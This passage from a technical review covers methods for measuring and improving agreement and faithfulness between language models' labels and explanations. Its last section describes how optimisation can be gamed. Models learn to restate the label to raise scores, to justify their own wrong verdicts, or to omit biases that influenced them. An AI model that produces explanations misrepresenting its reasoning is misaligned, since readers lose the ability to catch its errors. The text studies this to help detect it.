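The label and explanation can have a high similarity score and still differ in important ways. Suppose only two words contribute in the jogging example. "Jogging" contributes 0.1 to the label and "sleeping" contributes 0.9, while each contributes 0.5 to the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.78, even though the label barely depends on "jogging", which is half of the reason given in the explanation. The measure also leaves out the label's influence on the explanation, because it covers only the tokens that both outputs had as input.

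Published scores are much lower than this. Across 11 models, the newest from 2023, average scores on 100 e-SNLI examples ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 for explanations written after the label. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral scored higher than the base versions. But the models hadn't been trained for the task, and their accuracy was only 21% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Many of the labels were probably close to guesses, with little reasoning behind them to explain.

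Parcalabescu and Frank ran several older tests on the same models and data, and the results varied widely. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on e-SNLI, the share of examples that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. They argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The processes behind a consistent answer and explanation "may not even share parameters", and a model can also use shared parameters to produce contradictory answers. This extends the objection about the shared encoder, because even finding shared parameters wouldn't show whether an explanation is faithful.

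CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so later work uses faster estimates. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared the contributions for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated contributions in two ways, by hiding random parts of the input (LIME) and by using gradients (LIG). Besides cosine similarity, they computed a rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by importance. The table shows the range of average scores over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

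| Estimate of contributions | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| LIG | about 0.02 | 0.39 to 0.46 |

The label and the explanation can therefore look almost unrelated or moderately similar, depending on the method. No single threshold for an acceptable score would make sense, and a builder can only compare scores from the same method.

Scores also vary between explanations of the same answer. Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations per answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the average rank correlation under LIME was 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. In one example, the smaller model answered "windy" to a question about sails. Its highest-scoring explanation said that wind fills the sails, while its lowest-scoring one focused on calm seas. Scores were about the same for correct and incorrect answers, so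 they wouldn't help a reader spot a wrong label.

These models wrote their explanations in response to a prompt, without joint training on labels and explanations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts CC-SHAP to classifying emails, and the method could also be adapted to compare a joint fact-checker with a pair of separate models trained on the same data. The separate models would show how similar the input words' contributions to the label and the explanation are when the two outputs merely need the same words. Only a higher score for the joint model than for the separate models would suggest that joint training had brought the label and the explanation closer together.

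## Training and filtering for agreement

The remedy for mismatches that requires the fewest resources is to filter the model's outputs, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A judge model checks each output before anyone sees it, and the system withholds or regenerates any explanation that seems to support a label other than the one the model gave. The other remedies change the model's input or its training.

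### Filtering at run time

A filter requires one extra classification per output, and its effect depends on what the system does with the explanations it rejects. In a constructed example, a model labels 1,000 claims, 800 of them correctly. Its explanations support 760 of the correct labels and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. The filter passes 90% of the explanations that support their label and 10% of those that don't.

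| | No filter | Withhold | Regenerate, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations shown | 1,000 | 788 | 994 |
| Share that support their label | 86.0% | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| Label accuracy where an explanation appears | 80.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Wrong labels with a supporting explanation | 100 | 90 | 174 |

Withholding raises agreement by 12 points but removes 212 explanations, 86 of which supported their label. A fact-checking team could send the rejected outputs to a person for review, since 100 of the 212 have wrong labels.

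The last column assumes that the label stays the same and that every new attempt has the same chance of passing as the first, which is 86% for correct labels and 50% for wrong ones. Regenerating keeps nearly all the explanations and almost the same agreement, but it leaves 174 wrong labels with a supporting explanation, more than with no filter at all. Half of the wrong labels originally came with an explanation that could have warned the reader, and regenerating replaced most of those with explanations that support the label. A large language model can usually produce an explanation that passes the judge, as the 2025 system by Kumar and colleagues shows by having one model write a justification for each side of every claim.

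A system that regenerates should therefore record whether the first attempt passed. In the example, 87% of labels are correct when the first attempt passed and 53% when it failed. The difference may be smaller in real outputs. Chen and colleagues measured consistency by a model's answers to follow-up questions and found a correlation of only 0.10 between consistent explanations and correct answers, compared with 0.35 in the example.

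In an explanation-first model, a new explanation can also change the label. If the label changes between attempts, the system should report the label as uncertain instead of showing the first pair that passes the filter. In either design, measuring the result takes human readers or a second judge, because the judge that filters the outputs has already approved everything that remains.

### Adding background knowledge to the input

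A filter that checks one output at a time can't catch mutual contradictions. Jang and colleagues tried to prevent these by giving the model relevant facts from ConceptNet, the database that their search also uses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the entities from the context, such as the premise.
2. Find every ConceptNet fact that contains one of these entities. Each fact links two terms by a relation, as in "dirt bike, IsA, motorcycle".
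3. Score each fact as s = w · N/Nᵣ. Here w is ConceptNet's own weight for the fact, Nᵣ is the number of retrieved facts with the same relation, and N is a total that doesn't affect the ranking.
4. For each entity, turn the highest-scoring fact into a sentence and append it to the input after the word "Context:".

Dividing by Nᵣ favours rarer relations. Suppose a search finds eight facts with the vague relation "RelatedTo" and two with "IsA". If we leave out N, a "RelatedTo" fact with a weight of 2 scores 2/8 = 0.25, while an "IsA" fact with a weight of 1 scores 1/2 = 0.5 and ranks higher.

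For the premise about the man on a dirt bike, the method added the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle and two irrelevant facts about deserts and air. WT5-base then predicted entailment for both hypotheses, explaining each time that a dirt bike is a motorbike. The table shows how often the contradiction search succeeded with and without the added facts.

| Dataset | Model | Success rate before | Success rate after | Relative fall |
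|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 3.13% | 2.42% | 23% |
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 12.88% | 11.45% | 11% |
| CoS-E | CAGE | 0.42% | 0.11% | 74% |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 0.95% | 0.84% | 12% |

The largest fall is the least informative, because it means the search succeeded on one CoS-E question instead of four. For WT5-base on the same dataset, it succeeded on eight instead of nine. The method at least seems to do no harm, since label accuracy and human ratings of the explanations rose slightly for every model.

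Jang and colleagues also report that the method defended 58% of the attacked examples, meaning that the search found a contradiction for these items before but none afterwards. Unlike the success rate, which fell by only 11%, this figure leaves out items that had no contradiction before but have one now. These new cases made up 20% on average of the items that were inconsistent afterwards.

The new cases don't fully explain the gap, though. If 58 of every 100 inconsistent items become consistent, 42 remain. If those 42 are 80% of the new total, the total is about 53, a fall of nearly half, and only CAGE improved that much. For WT5-base on e-SNLI to have a defence rate of 58%, more than half of its remaining contradictions would have to be new. Jang and colleagues give no breakdown by model that would settle this, so the success rates are safer to use.

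It is also unclear how much the content of the facts matters. In one successful case, the model stopped generating the explanation "A dog is a bird", although the fact it received was that a dog is distinct from a cat. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals too. Appending random facts would test whether the content matters, since any change to the input might disrupt some of the contradictions.

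Other cases show that irrelevant facts do little to prevent contradictory explanations. In one, the added fact was that feet have fingerprints. Given a family with ocean waves lapping at their feet, the model predicted entailment and explained that the waves imply the family is at the beach. When the hypothesis was that the family is not at the beach, the model again predicted entailment and explained that the waves imply they are not.

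This remedy probably helps less with claim verification. ConceptNet can supply the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, but not the number of books Janet Leigh wrote. A model has to get that number from the evidence, and the E-BART output about The Millers shows that a model can contradict a fact in its input.

### Preference training on the PEX score

Zhao and Daumé train the model to imitate explanations chosen with their PEX score, which measures how much an explanation raises a model's confidence in its own label.

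Zhao and Daumé started with a model fine-tuned to classify reviews as truthful or deceptive. For each training review, the model predicted a label and generated 80 explanations for it, half of them at a higher sampling temperature for variety. They then paired the highest-scoring explanations (preferred) with the lowest-scoring ones (dispreferred). On the hotel reviews, they drew up to eight pairs per review from the top and bottom 10%, and kept only pairs with one score above zero and one below. On the product reviews, they used the top and bottom 5% without this condition, because many explanations of "deceptive" labels had low scores.

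Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on these pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred explanation relative to the other one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. To check whether the new explanations are more faithful, Zhao and Daumé compared them with the old ones in their student-model test, where student models learn to imitate the original model from a few explained examples.

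| Model and reviews | PEX before DPO | PEX after DPO | Student F1, labels only | Student F1, explanations before DPO | Student F1, explanations after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
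| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The average PEX score rose in all six cases, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Zhao and Daumé describe this as an improvement of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages mean little for a score that can be negative. The 292.3%, for example, is a rise of 3.8 points divided by a starting score of 1.3. In three of the six cases, the average explanation still made the model less confident in its label.

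One limit of DPO is the quality of the samples, because it can only make a model more likely to produce the better of the explanations it already generates. Even the best of Mistral's sampled explanations scored −2.8 on average for the product reviews, so the training data contained few explanations that supported the label.

The students scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than students who learned from the earlier explanations. With 10 examples, Yi-1.5's student on the product reviews had the largest but least certain gain, from 68.0 to 81.9, with margins of error of about 12 and 8 points. With 20 examples, the gain was 5.5 points.

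Zhao and Daumé treat the student test as a proxy for faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. But the original models' labels were mostly correct, so a student could imitate them well just by learning the task. An explanation that describes the usual features of deceptive reviews would help the student, whether or not the model relied on those features.

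Two controls would separate these possibilities. One is to score the students on the reviews that the original model got wrong, where knowledge of the task doesn't help. The other is to train some students on explanations that a different model wrote for the same labels, as Mayne and colleagues did in their test with similar questions. Without such controls, the gains show that the explanations became better teaching material, but not that they describe what led to the labels. The smallest rise in PEX also came with the largest gain for the students, another sign that the two scores measure different things.

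The procedure also has the original model predict the label and compute the PEX score, while the DPO-trained version writes the explanation. The DPO-trained version is then, in effect, a separate explainer trained to write explanations that the classifier scores highly. Developers who use it alone have to check that its labels are as accurate as the original model's.

### Training on answers that follow from an explanation

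Chen and colleagues aim for consistency across inputs. Their method, explanation-consistency fine-tuning, builds new training data in two steps. Given a question and its explanation, GPT-4 writes follow-up questions that the explanation should answer. Claude 2 then answers them consistently with the explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on this data.

Consistency here is the share of follow-up answers that match what a simulated user would expect from the first explanation. It rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. Average accuracy rose by two to three points, although it fell on three of the seven unseen datasets. When LLaMA-2 generated its own training data, consistency on one dataset rose by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

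Training can improve consistency by changing either the explanation or the answers. When asked whether one Marvel film came out after another, the model cited the same two release dates before and after training, though it gave slightly fuller titles afterward. Its consistency on follow-up questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers now agreed with those dates. This helps users who rely on the explanation to predict the model's answers.

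The method can also spread an error. In the paper's example about birds, the new training answer is that penguins can fly, because "all birds can fly". The answer and explanation are consistent, but training on them teaches the model something false. Someone building a fact-checker should apply the method only to explanations that people or reliable evidence have confirmed. The results suggest another reason to be careful with errors, since consistency improved by about 6% where the model's answer was correct and by only about 1% where it was wrong.

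### Adding a term to the joint loss

The standard joint loss doesn't compare the two outputs, so an obvious remedy is to add a third term that does. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds one when training a small T5 model on explanations written by a much larger model. T5 generates the label when the input has one prefix and the explanation when it has another, so the two outputs share parameters but neither is conditioned on the other.

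The new term aims to increase the *mutual information* between the internal representations for the two tasks, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The full loss is:

L = 0.5 · L(label) + 0.5 · L(explanation) + 0.1 · L(link)

To compute the link term, the method takes the highest probability the model gives each vocabulary word at any position in an output. This produces one list for the label and one for the explanation, and the term is the cross-entropy between them. A lower value means that the model gives high probability to similar words in both outputs, but it doesn't show that the explanation is a reason for the label. The derivation is also loose, because it maximises an upper bound on the mutual information, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information rises.

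Label accuracy with T5-base rose by 2.5 points on maths problems, 1.6 on a harder inference dataset and 0.6 on commonsense questions, and stayed the same on e-SNLI. The explanations didn't clearly improve. GPT-4 rated 50 explanations from each dataset, and the average rating was lower with the new term on three of the four, though all the differences were small. The correlation between explanation quality and label accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.42 on the maths problems, but stayed about the same or fell on the other datasets. Chen, Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the explanations supported the predicted labels, so the method's effect on agreement is unknown.

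Fact-checking systems have started to use similar ideas. *MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) verifies claims against text and charts, and adds a regulariser intended to keep the explanation consistent with the verdict. Developers who add such a term should also train the same model without it and compare the two with a judge model, because a rise in accuracy or in overlap with human explanations could have other causes.

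*REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the model's internal activations instead of its loss. The researchers fine-tune LLaMA-2 to output a verdict and then an explanation, and identify the training claims where fine-tuning corrected the original model's verdict or made a correct one wrong. They use 465 such claims to compute directions in the activations, then push the model towards those linked to corrections and away from those linked to new errors. They also cut passages of the explanation whose activations point in the wrong direction.

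On the RAW-FC claims, this raised macro F1 from 60.6 to 65.0. ChatGPT also rated the explanations as less misleading, with the score falling from 1.90 to 1.79. But Kong and colleagues choose each direction by how much it raises the probability of the correct verdict, and more accurate verdicts would tend to bring less misleading explanations anyway. These results therefore don't show that the link between the two outputs became stronger.

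### Rewarding explanations for what changed the label

Some recent work trains on signs of faithfulness instead of agreement. Human annotators can't supply the targets for this, so *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) derives them from the model. A feature attribution method estimates which word mattered most to the prediction, and that word becomes a one-word explanation for further training. Faithfulness improved on three classification tasks, with some transfer to longer explanations and new tasks. However, the targets can only be as faithful as the attribution method, and a single word doesn't state a reason for the label.

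In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) change the input to determine what a faithful explanation should mention. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer to say that Jordan wants to take credit, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

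The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The model generates 16 explanations for each input, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The added word changed the answer in half of the training examples, so always mentioning it gets the same average reward as never mentioning it.

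Before training, there was almost no correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. After training, the correlation on test examples with added words rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If the models mention the word about half the time, their explanations correctly include or omit it in roughly 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The improvement carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of influence. After training on added words, Llama's correlation for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" was 0.18.

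In a second experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the same models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their answer. The models learned this about as well or better, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. But they still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations, and often wrote that the word had no effect. The models did both tasks with the same parameters, but did not use their ability to detect the influence when writing explanations.

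Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which words changed the model's answers, although training can change those answers. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from answers shifting towards the old records, and they don't measure this shift. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the added word, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less information. The reward only checks whether the word appears, so "Jordan secretly stayed late to take credit" would earn it without explaining why secrecy matters.

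### How optimising agreement can fail

An explanation can agree with its label simply by restating it, and training can teach a model to do this. Zhao and Daumé publish two explanations generated before DPO and two generated after it. Both of the later ones open by stating the label ("The review is truthful for the following reasons" and "three main reasons why the review is deceptive"), while neither of the earlier ones does. The PEX scores rose from −2.7 to 2.0 in one pair and from −6.0 to −0.6 in the other. Two examples don't prove that the opening caused the rise, but stating the label in the "analysis" could easily increase a model's confidence in it.

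Any score that rewards an explanation for agreeing with the label is highest when the explanation just restates the label, so the training procedure has to remove this shortcut. A developer can delete sentences that state the label before computing the reward, then compare the resulting score with the score for the label alone. This won't catch subtler leaks, such as template wording that differs from one label to another.

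Agreement on wrong verdicts is harder to prevent, because the reward for an explanation that supports the predicted label is the same whether that label is right or wrong. If training raised the agreement between E-BART's labels and explanations to 100% without improving the model's accuracy, every wrong label would have an explanation that supports it.

Rewarding explanations that support the correct label avoids this but creates another problem. The model learns to generate explanations for the correct label even when it predicts a different one, which may warn the reader but doesn't explain the prediction. In one reward of this type, an outside judge tries to recover the correct label from the explanation. Cheah and colleagues argue that this reward favours plausibility and may teach a model to leave out the biases that influenced it.

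The choice depends on what the explanation is for. If readers use it to catch mistakes, a builder should track how often explanations agree with wrong labels, and stop training when that rate starts to rise. The rise means the model is learning to generate explanations that support its errors. This also raises the overall agreement rate, which will look like an improvement.
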